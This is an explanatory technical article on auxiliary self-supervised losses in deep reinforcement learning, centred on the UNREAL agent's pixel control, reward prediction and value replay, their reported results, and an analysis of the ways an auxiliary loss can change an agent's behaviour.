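# Auxiliary self-supervised losses in deep reinforcement learning and their effect on what agents do

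## How a deep reinforcement-learning agent is trained and where an auxiliary loss enters

Auxiliary self-supervised losses are extra training objectives for a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learns to act by trial and error. The agent's main objective is to collect reward. The auxiliary losses train the network to predict other things, such as the next camera image or the action that led from one image to the next. They are called "self-supervised" because the prediction targets come from the agent's own observations, actions and rewards, so nobody has to label anything. Their stated purpose is to help the network form better internal features and so learn the rewarded task from less experience.

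An auxiliary loss may only make an agent learn faster. It may also lead the agent to do its training task in a different way, act differently in situations it never met in training, or, at the extreme, pursue the auxiliary target itself. Discussions often conflate these possibilities, although evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Telling them apart requires knowing which parts of the network each loss can update, so this section first describes the standard training setup.

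### Policy, reward and value

Picture an agent in a maze. At every time step it receives a small colour image of whatever lies in front of it (the observation) and takes one of four actions: forward, back, turn left, turn right. Reaching the goal yields a reward of 10, and every other step yields 0. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

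G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 10 is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6, from 50 steps away, and about 1.3 from 200 steps away. Short routes therefore have higher returns than long ones, even though the reward at the goal is the same.

The value function V(s) is the average return the agent would get from situation s if it kept following its current policy. The same corridor has a low value for an agent that wanders at random and a high value for one that knows the way to the reward. The standard goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) also uses this formulation.

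Many agents learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a running estimate of the value function. Suppose the agent is at a junction where the critic's estimate is 4, turns left, and goes on to collect a return of 6. The difference, +2, is the advantage of that action, and the training step makes left turns more probable at similar junctions. A negative advantage would make them less probable. The training step also moves the critic's estimate from 4 towards 6. Practical algorithms add up the rewards over the next n steps and use the critic's estimate for the rest, so they can update before the full return is known. They usually also add a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy does not settle on particular actions too early. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, give the full loss for A2C, a common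 actor-critic algorithm, as the policy loss plus 0.5 times the value loss plus 0.001 times the bonus term. A sum like this is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_RL.

Experience is on-policy if the agent's current policy produced it and off-policy if another policy did. Off-policy experience usually comes from earlier versions of the same agent, whose steps are stored in a replay buffer. A2C needs on-policy data because its policy update estimates how the return of the current policy would change. Q-learning, which Murphy (2024) classes as off-policy in *Reinforcement Learning*, can reuse old steps because it estimates the return of the best available action, whichever action the agent took.

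A one-step prediction loss depends even less on which policy collected the data. An image of a corridor, a step forward and the image that followed are a valid training example no matter which policy chose the step. Designers can therefore train the policy on fresh data and compute the auxiliary loss on stored data, as Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) did in *Loss is its own Reward* with a replay memory of under 10,000 steps.

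### One encoder, several heads

The agent's network has an encoder, also called the trunk, and several heads. The encoder turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features, which together make up the representation. Each head is a small network that takes the features as input and produces one kind of output. The policy head outputs action probabilities, the value head outputs the critic's estimate, and an auxiliary head might output a prediction of the next image. In the agent that Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal trained, the encoder consists of three convolutional layers (which pick out local visual patterns), one fully connected layer and a memory layer, whose output goes to all the heads. The encoder includes memory because a single image rarely shows where in a maze the agent is.

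Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, by gradient steps. A loss is one number that measures how badly the network did on a batch of data. The gradient for a weight w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose slightly, and the step moves w a little the other way:

w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. A weight inside a head affects only that head's output, so only that head's loss moves it. A weight in the encoder affects every output. Each loss has its own gradient for it, and the step follows the sum.

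In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana studied supervised networks with several outputs and traced every benefit he found to the summing of gradients at the shared layer. One of his test problems is relevant to what auxiliary losses might do to a policy. He built a task that the network could solve equally well in two ways, A and C, and trained it alongside a second task that could be solved by A or B but strongly favoured B. The first task usually ended in C, even though A was the solution the two tasks had in common, because the second task's gradients pushed the shared features away from A. The problem was artificial and involved no reward, but it shows clearly that an extra task can determine which of two equally good solutions the main task reaches.

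### The joint loss

With one auxiliary loss, the quantity that training reduces is

L = L_RL + λ·L_aux

where λ, the auxiliary weight, sets how much the extra loss counts. With several auxiliary losses, each has its own λ and the terms add up.

If L_RL has a gradient of 0.2 for an encoder weight and L_aux has a gradient of −0.5, then λ = 0.1 gives a total gradient of 0.15, and the weight falls more slowly than it would under L_RL alone. With λ = 1 the total is −0.3, and the weight rises instead. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the loss it multiplies. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal got their best results with values from 10 to 500, depending on the scenario and the prediction target. They say these values are far larger than those in other work because of how they rescaled the loss. The agent's score fell when λ was too small or too large.

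A stop-gradient blocks gradients from passing back through some point in the network. Numbers still pass through that point unchanged when the network computes its outputs, but the loss above it cannot change the weights below it. The table lists which weights each loss changes.

| Arrangement | Encoder | Policy and value heads | Auxiliary head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stop-gradient | L_RL and λ·L_aux | L_RL | λ·L_aux |
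| Stop-gradient under the auxiliary head | L_RL | L_RL | λ·L_aux |
| Stop-gradient under the policy and value heads | λ·L_aux | L_RL | λ·L_aux |

In the first row, L_aux does not update the weights of the policy head. A step on L_aux alone can still change the action probabilities, because it changes the features that the policy head receives from the encoder. The policy, as a rule from observations to actions, consists of both the encoder and the policy head.

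In the second row, the auxiliary head learns to predict as well as the existing features allow, without affecting them. The policy learns as if the auxiliary loss were absent, except for incidental effects such as a shared cap on gradient size. In the third row, reward trains only the heads, and the features come entirely from the auxiliary loss. Echchahed and Castro call such an encoder "decoupled" and cite Zheng and colleagues (2021), who found that predicting randomly chosen quantities produced useful features even when the main task did not train the encoder.

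Ordinary actor-critic code contains a stop-gradient even without an auxiliary loss. In the sample code of a tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research arm of a Canadian bank, the policy loss treats the advantage as a fixed number, so training cannot lower that loss by distorting the critic's estimate.

An auxiliary loss changes the network's weights through its own gradient and does not reward the agent for any action. An auxiliary reward is added to the reward itself, so it counts toward the return, and training makes the actions that collect it more probable. Despite its title, *Loss is its own Reward* adds only losses, not rewards, in its experiments. Shelhamer and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for its own loss as a possible next step.

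Echchahed and Castro use "auxiliary task" for an extra prediction with its own head and weights, and "auxiliary loss" for anything optimised alongside the reinforcement-learning objective, with or without such a head. Both train the encoder in the same way, so "auxiliary loss" refers to both from here on.

### Why reward alone was not enough

An untrained agent in the maze may wander for thousands of steps before it reaches the goal. Until then every reward is 0, so the critic learns to predict 0, the advantages shrink towards 0, and L_RL yields almost no gradient for the encoder. But the agent receives an image at every step. In Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's set-up, each image is 64 by 112 pixels in three colours, so a head can try to predict 21,504 numbers per step. Machado, in the University of Alberta course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, points out that the observation is rich in information compared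 with the reward, which a few bits can encode. He says auxiliary losses "densify" the gradients, mainly early in training.

An auxiliary loss can have a large effect. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal cut the stretch of experience behind each A2C update from 128 steps to 8 in three scenarios of a first-person 3D game, and plain A2C stopped learning. They then added a head that predicted a discounted sum of the current and future images (or, in the simplest version, just reproduced the current one). Performance matched and sometimes exceeded that of the 128-step agent. In one scenario, they also tried restoring the original batch size by running more copies of the game without an auxiliary loss, but this did not help. The extra targets therefore seem to have mattered, not just the amount of data per update.

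They point out two possible explanations for a gain like this. The auxiliary gradients may lead the network to the features it would have found anyway, but sooner, or to different features. We cannot tell which from scores alone. A dense signal also isn't necessarily relevant, since most of those 21,504 numbers may describe the walls. Echchahed and Castro list among the method's limitations that an auxiliary task isn't guaranteed to help the main one.

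### From hints to self-supervision

Auxiliary losses are older than deep reinforcement learning. Around 1990 Suddarth and Kergosien gave small supervised networks an extra output, a "hint", chosen for its relation to the main one, and found that this removed points where training got stuck. Caruana (1993) named the broader approach in *Multitask Learning*. In a longer paper of the same title, Caruana (1997) added eight outputs, such as the positions of the road's edges, to a network that steered on a simulated road. Its steering error was 16 per cent lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. He described the extra tasks as an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others, and warned that some biases hurt. In 2016 several groups brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Mirowski and colleagues had a navigating agent predict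 depth. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built the UNREAL agent, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. Shelhamer and colleagues compared a range of losses that needed only the agent's ordinary experience.

Shelhamer and colleagues took trained Atari agents, destroyed the weights of the policy and value outputs, kept everything else, and trained the agents again. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned. This suggests that finding good features takes up much of the training time, though the experiment may exaggerate the effect because the surviving features came from agents that already played well.

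Shelhamer and colleagues trained encoders on auxiliary losses before any reinforcement learning, using 100,000 steps of random play in each of six games. One head was trained to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, another to detect a frame swapped in from a nearby moment, and a third to infer the actions taken between frames. With all three losses together, the area under the learning curve was on average 2.7 times the baseline's over the first 10 million updates and 1.3 times over the full 60 million. Shelhamer and colleagues describe the final returns as nearly equal or better, which is true of the combined losses but not of every loss alone. After pre-training on only the swapped-frame loss, agents ended at 37 per cent of the baseline's return in Breakout and 61 per cent in BeamRider.

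In the reported comparison on Pong, adding the auxiliary losses during reinforcement learning worked better than pre-training with them. The loss for inferring actions failed when used for pre-training but beat the baseline when optimized jointly with the reinforcement-learning loss. The proposed explanation is that joint training keeps the auxiliary loss on the data the current policy produces, and that this benefit outweighed any interference between the losses.

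They also ran the reverse test, freezing features trained on reward alone and attaching new auxiliary heads, much like the second row of the table above. On most of the auxiliary predictions, accuracy was more than 30 per cent lower than that of a network trained end to end for the prediction. The frozen features lacked much of the information needed for the auxiliary predictions, so training on both reward and auxiliary losses should make an encoder retain information that it would lose if trained on reward alone.

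## UNREAL: pixel control, reward prediction and value replay

The UNREAL agent (UNsupervised REinforcement and Auxiliary Learning) trains one network on its reinforcement-learning loss and three further losses at the same time. Its main addition, pixel control, trains the network to learn which action would most change each small patch of the screen. Most of the losses that Shelhamer and colleagues tried instead train a network to recognise what happened in a stretch of experience.

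Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind built UNREAL on the hypothesis that an agent able to control its future experience can achieve any goal it is given. Their example is a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pick up red objects, move towards them, or cry until its parents bring them. These skills are useful for many other goals, but an agent doesn't need them to reproduce the red in an image.

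### The base agent and the combined loss

The base agent learns by A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a close relative of A2C. In A3C, many copies of the agent, 32 in UNREAL, play in parallel and update one shared set of weights without waiting for each other. Each copy receives an 84 by 84 colour image, which passes through two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer with 256 outputs. Those outputs, the previous action and the current reward go into an LSTM, a memory layer whose state carries over from one step to the next. Two linear heads turn the LSTM's output into action probabilities and a value estimate. Everything up to and including the LSTM is the encoder.

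Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agent on Atari games and on Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game. Labyrinth runs at 60 frames per second and each action lasts four frames, so the agent chooses among 17 actions 15 times per second. After every 20 steps, it performs an A3C update on those steps, together with an update on the auxiliary losses. The auxiliary losses use a replay buffer of the latest 2,000 observations, actions and rewards. The buffer holds a little over two minutes of play, so the stored steps all come from recent versions of the policy.

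The combined loss is

L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR·L_VR + λ_PC·Σ_c L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ + λ_RP·L_RP

where VR stands for value replay, PC for pixel control and RP for reward prediction. The sum runs over the pixel-control tasks c, one for each patch of the screen.

| Loss | Training data | Weight | Use of the output outside this loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C | The latest 20 steps | 1 | Chooses actions and supplies the value estimate |
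| Pixel control | Replayed sequences | 0.01 to 0.1 on Labyrinth, 0.0001 to 0.01 on Atari | None |
| Reward prediction | Replayed sequences, half of them ending in a reward | 1 | None |
| Value replay | Replayed sequences, without rebalancing | 1 | Supplies the value estimate |

Jaderberg and colleagues drew λ_PC at random from the ranges in the table. Atari needed a wider range because some games change far more pixels per step than others. Even small values of λ_PC can give pixel control a large share of the gradient, because λ_PC multiplies a sum over 400 patches.

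### Pixel control

The pixel-control loss uses the central 80 by 80 pixels of the image, divided into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, each 4 by 4 pixels. Each cell has its own task, which is to make that part of the image change as much as possible. The pseudo-reward for a cell is the absolute difference between the new frame and the previous one, averaged over the cell's 16 pixels and three colour channels.

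Suppose colours run from 0 to 255 and the agent turns, sliding the edge of a wall across half of a cell. Eight pixels change from (100, 100, 100) to (160, 130, 100) and the other eight do not change. Each changed pixel contributes 60 + 30 + 0 = 90, for a total of 720. Dividing by the 48 colour values in the cell gives a pseudo-reward of 15. A cell that shows plain sky before and after the turn gets 0.

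For each cell, a head estimates Q⁽ᶜ⁾(s, a). This is the discounted total of future pixel change in the cell if the agent takes action a in situation s and then always acts to change that cell as much as it can. The head learns by n-step Q-learning, with the loss

L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ = E[(R⁽ᶜ⁾ + γⁿ·max_a′ Q⁽ᶜ⁾(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q⁽ᶜ⁾(s, a; θ))²]

R⁽ᶜ⁾ is the discounted sum of the next n pseudo-rewards, s′ is the situation n steps later, θ is the current weights and θ⁻ is an earlier copy of them. If n = 3, γ = 0.9 and the pseudo-rewards are 15, 0 and 6, then R⁽ᶜ⁾ = 15 + 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 19.86. If the best action in s′ has an estimated value of 20, the target is 19.86 + 0.729 × 20 = 34.44. With a current estimate of 30, the error is 4.44 and the loss is about 19.7. The gradient step raises the estimate and updates the encoder.

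Because Q-learning is off-policy, the head can learn from steps that the main policy chose. But the n steps before s′ still follow the main policy, which makes the estimates somewhat inaccurate. In their conference slides, Jaderberg and colleagues say feature learning needs no correction for this.

UNREAL uses one deconvolutional head for all the cells, because a separate network for each would take a lot of computation. The head expands a small map into a larger one. A linear layer turns the LSTM's output into 32 maps of 7 by 7. One deconvolution enlarges them to 9 by 9, and two more, side by side, produce maps of 20 by 20. One of these two gives a baseline value for each cell, and the other gives each action's advantage over that baseline. With 17 actions on Labyrinth, together they yield 17 × 20 × 20 = 6,800 estimates per step. The published version of the paper is a better guide for rebuilding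 the agent than the preprint, which leaves out the 9 by 9 stage and whose layers would therefore produce maps of 16 by 16.

Choosing the highest-valued action for one cell at every step would be a policy for changing that cell. UNREAL therefore learns 400 such policies, and none of them ever controls the agent. It always acts with the base A3C policy. The stated objective makes the separation visible:

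maximise E_π[R] + λ_C·Σ_c E_πc[R⁽ᶜ⁾]

The first term is the expected return of the main policy π, and each term in the sum is the expected pixel change under a different policy, π_c. The main policy is therefore not rewarded for changing pixels, whereas it would be if pixel change were an auxiliary reward and the objective were E_π[R + λ·Σ_c R⁽ᶜ⁾]. The loss that the network actually minimises doesn't reward pixel change either, since it only measures the error of the estimates. An agent facing a blank wall has a low pixel-control loss if it correctly estimates that little will change whatever it does.

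Pixel control can therefore affect behaviour only through the shared encoder. The thesis *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that if the pixel-control loss is too large, it might bias the features towards whatever changes pixels most, and the agent might then seek out noisy, unpredictable states. Testing this would require an experiment that varies λ_PC and records where the agent goes.

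Jaderberg and colleagues also tried feature control, which replaces the pixels with the activations of hidden units in the agent's own network. They used the 32 × 9 × 9 = 2,592 units of the second convolutional layer and a head like the one for pixel control. They reasoned that these units already respond to things that matter for the task, so learning to activate them might be more useful than learning to change raw pixels. They tested it on only one level, where it did slightly worse than pixel control and clearly better than plain A3C. As in pixel control, the agent never used the learned policies to choose its actions, but *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later used policies of this kind to drive an agent's behaviour.

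### Reward prediction

The reward-prediction head receives three consecutive observations and classifies the reward on the next, unseen frame as positive, negative or zero. The agent's convolutional network processes each observation, and a layer of 128 units combines the three outputs and feeds the classifier. The head bypasses the LSTM, so its loss trains the convolutional network but not the LSTM. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted to limit the time span of the task, so the head uses only a few frames of history and predicts only the immediate reward.

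Rewards are rare, which would normally make reward prediction a poor training signal. If 10 of the 2,000 steps in the buffer carry a reward, a head that always predicts zero is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and most training examples teach the encoder nothing about what a reward looks like. UNREAL avoids this by drawing half of its examples from the rewarding steps and half from the rest. The head is then trained on rewarding steps 100 times as often, and always predicting zero is right only half the time.

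Rebalancing makes the head predict reward far too often in ordinary play. But no other part of the agent uses its predictions, so Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that they can skew the data without biasing the value function or the policy.

### Value replay

Value replay trains the existing critic, without adding a head, on sequences of 20 stored steps in the same way that A3C trains it on fresh steps. This gets more use out of each experience and also varies the targets. In a fresh batch of 20 steps, the target for the first step contains 20 real rewards plus the critic's estimate of the rest, while the target for the last step contains only one real reward plus that estimate. Replay cuts the sequences at random places, so a step that was last in its batch may come first and get a target with many more real rewards. The critic can also use features that reward prediction has produced since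 the agent took those steps.

Unlike the other two additions, value replay does more than shape features, because it trains the critic that the agent uses to compute advantages. In the earlier junction example, a return of 6 against the critic's estimate of 4 gave the left turn an advantage of +2. If replay had raised the estimate to 5, the same return would give an advantage of +1, and the training step would strengthen the left turn half as much.

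Subtracting a different value estimate at the junction changes how noisy the policy update is, but not its average direction. However, A3C also uses the critic to estimate all rewards beyond the 20-step window, and errors in that estimate do change the average direction. Value replay can therefore affect the policy through both the features and the critic's estimates. Results for the full UNREAL agent mix these effects, so the runs with only pixel control or only reward prediction are better evidence of what feature shaping can do.

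### Results on Labyrinth and Atari

The 13 Labyrinth levels were two fruit-gathering levels, six mazes with a fixed layout, three mazes with a new layout in every episode, and two games of laser tag. On a scale where an expert human scores 100 per cent, A3C averaged 54 per cent and UNREAL 87 per cent, an increase of about 60 per cent. The median more than doubled, from 45 to 92 per cent. The paper mistakenly describes the mean as more than doubling. UNREAL needed on average about a tenth of the steps to match A3C's best performance, and on one maze an eighteenth.

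These numbers depend on how Jaderberg and colleagues chose the runs. They trained each kind of agent about 50 times (the main text says 50, an appendix 45) with randomly drawn learning rates and weights for the bonus that keeps action probabilities spread out. For agents with pixel control, they also drew λ_PC at random. The headline scores average the best three runs at each point in training, so the three may differ from one point to the next. The speed-ups come from the best five runs. An appendix to the published version also gives averages over every run in the sweep.

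| Losses added to A3C | Best three runs | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value replay | 57% | 29% |
| Reward prediction | 72% | 38% |
| Reward prediction and value replay | 79% | 41% |
| Pixel control | 81% | 45% |
| All three (UNREAL) | 87% | 53% |

The 87 per cent figure is therefore what someone could expect after training dozens of agents and keeping the best, while a single run with random settings averaged 53 per cent. The ranking is the same in both columns, so UNREAL's lead over the partial versions probably didn't come from the selection of runs. Pixel control accounts for most of the gain. It raised the best runs by 27 points on its own, compared with 33 for all three losses together. The benefits of the losses overlap, since their separate gains of 27, 18 and 3 points add up to 48.

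On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880 per cent of the human score, with a median of 250 per cent. The strongest earlier agent in the comparison, a version of Q-learning with prioritised replay, averaged 592 per cent. Pixel control added little here, since the agent with only reward prediction and value replay reached 861 per cent.

A few games dominate the Atari mean. In a separate test, Jaderberg and colleagues took the best run on each game and started it from random positions, which gave a mean of 1,453 per cent and a median of 331 per cent. James Bond alone, at 20,572 per cent, contributed about 361 points to that mean. The same agents scored 0 per cent on Venture and Enduro. The median is a better guide to performance on a typical game. All of these figures date from 2016 and 2017.

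*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) added pixel control to a different base agent, IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic agent, on 30 first-person tasks. The design was the same except that the grid had 18 by 24 cells to fit a rectangular image. Pixel control raised scores with and without PopArt, a method for balancing tasks whose rewards differ in size.

These experiments are good evidence that auxiliary losses speed up learning. They also show that agents with these losses ended training with better policies for the training task than agents without them. We can't tell from average scores whether UNREAL found different routes through the mazes or followed similar routes with fewer mistakes. Jaderberg and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels, so the scores are little evidence of what the agents would do in unfamiliar environments.

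### Controlling, predicting and reconstructing pixels

To test whether any dense prediction target would have done as well as pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues trained A3C with two simpler losses on Labyrinth navigation levels. The first trained the network to reconstruct the current image. The second trained it to predict how much each part of the image would change at the next step, which is the pixel-control pseudo-reward without any planning ahead. They retuned the learning rate and auxiliary weight for every method on every level and compared the five best settings of each. They mention three levels in the text, but the published curves for these two losses cover two.

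Pixel control came first and change prediction second. Reconstruction sped up early learning, but the agents trained with it finished below plain A3C.

An auxiliary loss can speed up early learning and still leave the agent with a worse policy. Final scores were lower with reconstruction, at least within the 70 to 80 million steps that the curves cover, so it probably did more than bring the network sooner to the features that reward alone would have found. The auxiliary weight λ was tuned, so a poor choice of λ probably doesn't explain the difference.

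Jaderberg and colleagues hypothesize that reconstruction puts too much focus on irrelevant parts of the image. Rewarding objects are rarely in view in these mazes, so the network mostly has to reproduce walls and floor. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One could test it by leaving the walls out of the reconstruction target, or by checking whether the reconstructing agents' features carry less information about apples and goals.

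Reconstruction doesn't always hurt. In Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's experiments, adding a head that reproduced the current image got an A2C agent learning again after it had stopped. This is compatible with the Labyrinth result, because an agent that learns nothing has no good features to lose, whereas A3C on Labyrinth was already learning useful ones from reward.

### What later agents kept

*Beyond Isolation* (2026) describes auxiliary tasks as typical of modern reinforcement-learning frameworks, but the targets have changed since UNREAL. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, traces a line of work that moved to image reconstruction and to contrastive losses, which train the encoder to match two views of the same scene. MR.Q and DreamerV3, the two designs that several of the newest agents build on, both include reward prediction but not pixel control.

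*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduced MR.Q, whose encoder learns to predict the reward, the end of the episode and the features of the next observation. Unlike UNREAL's, this encoder is fully decoupled. The paper also gives a reason why reward prediction should help. If the value estimate is a linear function of the features, its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a worst-case sum of the errors in predicting rewards and next features. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so the bound is loose, but it links accurate reward prediction to accurate values. The bound does not hold for MR.Q itself, which uses a non-linear value network.

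*Beyond Isolation* adopts MR.Q's losses for continuous control, and *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on them for agents that learn many tasks at once. How much the reward term contributes depends on the setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) switched MR.Q's losses off one at a time:

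| Losses that train the encoder | Return |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 10,492 |
| All except reward prediction | 10,455 |
| All except next-feature prediction | 10,630 |
| None (random features) | 2,987 |

The agent needed some auxiliary loss, but neither of the two main ones was essential. Every step in this task yields an informative reward, and the paper cautions that the result might differ with sparse rewards, the problem UNREAL's reward prediction was meant to solve.

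*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which has components similar to UNREAL's reward prediction and value replay. DreamerV3 trains its critic partly on replayed experience, with a weight of 0.3 on that loss. Unlike UNREAL, it trains its policy on imagined sequences of future states, using the reward predictor's outputs as the rewards. An error in the predictor therefore changes what the policy learns to seek, so reward prediction in DreamerV3 is not strictly an auxiliary loss.

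A stop-gradient lets the reward predictor keep predicting rewards without shaping the agent's features. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a Dreamer variant that predicts future features instead of reconstructing images, scored 16.2 per cent on the survival game Crafter. The score fell to 12.7 per cent with this stop-gradient and to 3.2 per cent without the feature-prediction loss. Reward prediction thus still seems useful for shaping features, though it is less important here than feature prediction.

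*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise found that predicting reward helped a team of agents less than predicting how their teammates would move. It attributes this to reward prediction largely repeating what the critic already learns. Similar repetition may partly explain why the gains from UNREAL's losses overlapped, since value replay and reward prediction both train the network on reward.

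Auxiliary losses with newer prediction targets can still hurt learning, as reconstruction did in 2016. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added a loss for predicting the network's own next features and found it crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that such a loss helps when the reward carries little information and interferes when the reward alone is enough to learn from.

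## The argument that an auxiliary loss cannot bias the policy, and what "bias" can mean

UNREAL trains its reward-prediction head on rewarding steps far more often than the agent encounters them. Jaderberg and colleagues argued that because the head only shapes features, they could skew its data "without biasing the value function or policy". In the same sentence, they acknowledged that the skew biases how the features form. The policy and value heads compute their outputs entirely from those features, so the claim needs some reason why a bias in the features would not carry over to the policy or value function.

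The claim is correct if "bias" means a systematic error in an estimate. In the earlier example, where 10 of the 2,000 steps in the buffer are rewarding, rebalancing multiplies the odds of reward by 199. Suppose a reward of 10 follows a certain view one time in ten, so the true expected reward on the next step is 1. Rebalancing raises the odds from 1:9 to about 22:1, and a critic trained on the rebalanced data would predict a reward of about 9.6. Every advantage the agent computed from that critic would be wrong. The reward-prediction head has the same error, but the agent never computes an advantage from it. Jaderberg and colleagues probably had this kind of error in mind, because they did not skew the data for value replay, which does train the critic.

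Just before this passage, they describe pixel control differently. Because the main policy shares weights with the 400 pixel-changing policies, they write, the agent "must balance" doing well on reward with doing well on the auxiliary tasks. An agent that has to balance two aims may end up with less reward than it could have had. The reward-prediction head also trains shared layers, and the agent doesn't act on the outputs of either head. So if sharing weights forces a compromise with pixel control, it could also force one with reward prediction.

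### Four senses of bias

Part of the trouble is that "bias" can mean inductive bias as well as statistical bias. Gordon and desJardins, building on Mitchell's 1980 definition, treat inductive bias as any basis for preferring one generalization to another. An auxiliary loss is a bias in this sense by design, and Caruana recommended extra tasks because they provide one.

Neither meaning tells us what the agent will do differently. It is more useful to compare an agent that has the auxiliary loss with a matched agent that lacks it, and to ask which of four things differs:

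- Speed of learning. One agent needs fewer steps to reach a given return, though both may end up doing the same thing.
- The final policy on the training task. Once learning has levelled off, the agents act differently in the situations they trained in. The return may be higher, lower or the same.
- Behaviour in new situations. The agents act differently somewhere that training never took them, even if they act alike in training.
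- Pursuit of the auxiliary target. The agent acts to bring the target about for its own sake. With pixel control, for example, it might give up reward to stand in front of a flickering wall.

Researchers often add auxiliary losses because they want one of these effects, which means they already accept that the loss can change what the agent does. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal call a representation better if it leads to a better final policy or to learning the same policy faster. Echchahed and Castro count better exploration and better generalization among the possible benefits. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) aims to change behaviour in new situations. Its network learns to imitate recorded actions, and an auxiliary loss updates the encoder but not the policy head. The paper still credits that loss with helping the policy generalize.

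### The argument in five premises

Jaderberg and colleagues made their claim about one head of one agent. Extending it to auxiliary losses in general would take five premises.

| Premise | Content | Bias that can appear if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separation | The auxiliary outputs neither choose actions nor enter the reward | Pursuit of the auxiliary target |
| 2. Capacity | The shared network can serve both losses without giving up reward | A final policy with a lower return |
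| 3. Sufficiency | The features keep everything the best policy needs | A final policy with a lower return |
| 4. Convergence | Training reaches the same policy by whatever path | A different final policy, possibly with the same return |
| 5. Coverage | Reward in the training situations also settles what to do in new ones | Different behaviour in new situations |

If all five hold, an auxiliary loss can change only the speed of learning.

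Separation rests on a fact about gradients. Let ℓ be the auxiliary loss on one observation and d the distribution of observations that the current policy produces. The average loss depends on the weights both through the predictions and through d, so its full gradient has two terms:

∇E_d[ℓ] = E_d[∇ℓ] + E_d[ℓ·∇log d]

A step along the first term improves the predictions for observations the agent has already collected, while a step along the second would change the policy so that the agent encountered easily predicted observations more often. Ordinary auxiliary training treats the collected data as fixed and computes only the first term. An agent with an image-prediction loss therefore gets no training signal for staring at a predictable blank wall. If a designer added −ℓ to the reward, the policy update would include the second term, and the agent would learn to seek out whatever it predicts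 well.

The capacity two losses need depends on how much they have in common. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analysed linear regression tasks that share one layer but have separate outputs, where each task needs only one feature from the shared layer. They proved that if the layer has at least as many features as there are tasks, the joint loss has an optimum at which every task gets the same solution it would have alone.

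For an encoder with less room, Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a limit:

Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC

Here I(Z; Y_t) is the information that the features Z carry about the target of task t, C is the most information they can carry about the input, and TC (total correlation) measures how much the targets overlap. Suppose the features can hold one bit and there are two targets, each a fair coin flip. If the targets are independent, TC is 0, and features that predict one target perfectly carry no information about the other. TC rises to 1 if the targets are copies of each other, because the same bit then predicts both. Both results concern supervised prediction. A real encoder with 256 outputs can hold far more than one bit, but predicting thousands of pixel values may also require far more information than choosing among 17 actions.

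*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single shared weight θ. The main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². If training starts at θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards, so the auxiliary loss helps at first. But with λ = 1, the joint loss has its minimum at θ = 5, where the two gradients, −10 and +10, cancel. Training stops there with the main loss at 25, although 0 was possible. With λ = 0.1, θ settles at about 9.1 and the main loss at about 0.8. The same auxiliary loss can speed up learning and worsen the final result, a pattern similar to that of image reconstruction on Labyrinth.

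An encoder with enough capacity for the right features may still not learn them. On Labyrinth's fruit-gathering levels, apples give positive reward and lemons negative. If the encoder gave both fruits the same features, no policy head could learn to treat them differently. Echchahed and Castro argue that features with too little information prevent the agent from reaching the optimal policy, while too much information slows learning. The risk is greatest when a stop-gradient keeps the reinforcement-learning loss from updating the encoder, because that loss then cannot correct the features.

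Convergence is doubtful even without an auxiliary loss, since networks that start from different random weights rarely end up identical. Caruana tested how a second task changes the odds. He built one task that, on its own, ended equally often in solution A or solution B, and another that ended equally often in A or C. When he trained them together, both usually ended in A. The first task could be solved well either way, so its error alone would barely have revealed the change. (In his follow-up, described earlier, the task with solutions A and B strongly preferred B, and this drove the other task away from A and into C.)

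A guarantee that training converges doesn't make this premise true. Du and colleagues proved that an update which drops the auxiliary gradient whenever it opposes the main one still reaches a local minimum of the main loss, given small enough steps. That may not be the minimum that training on the main loss alone would have reached. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because a small early change in the policy also changes the data the agent learns from next.

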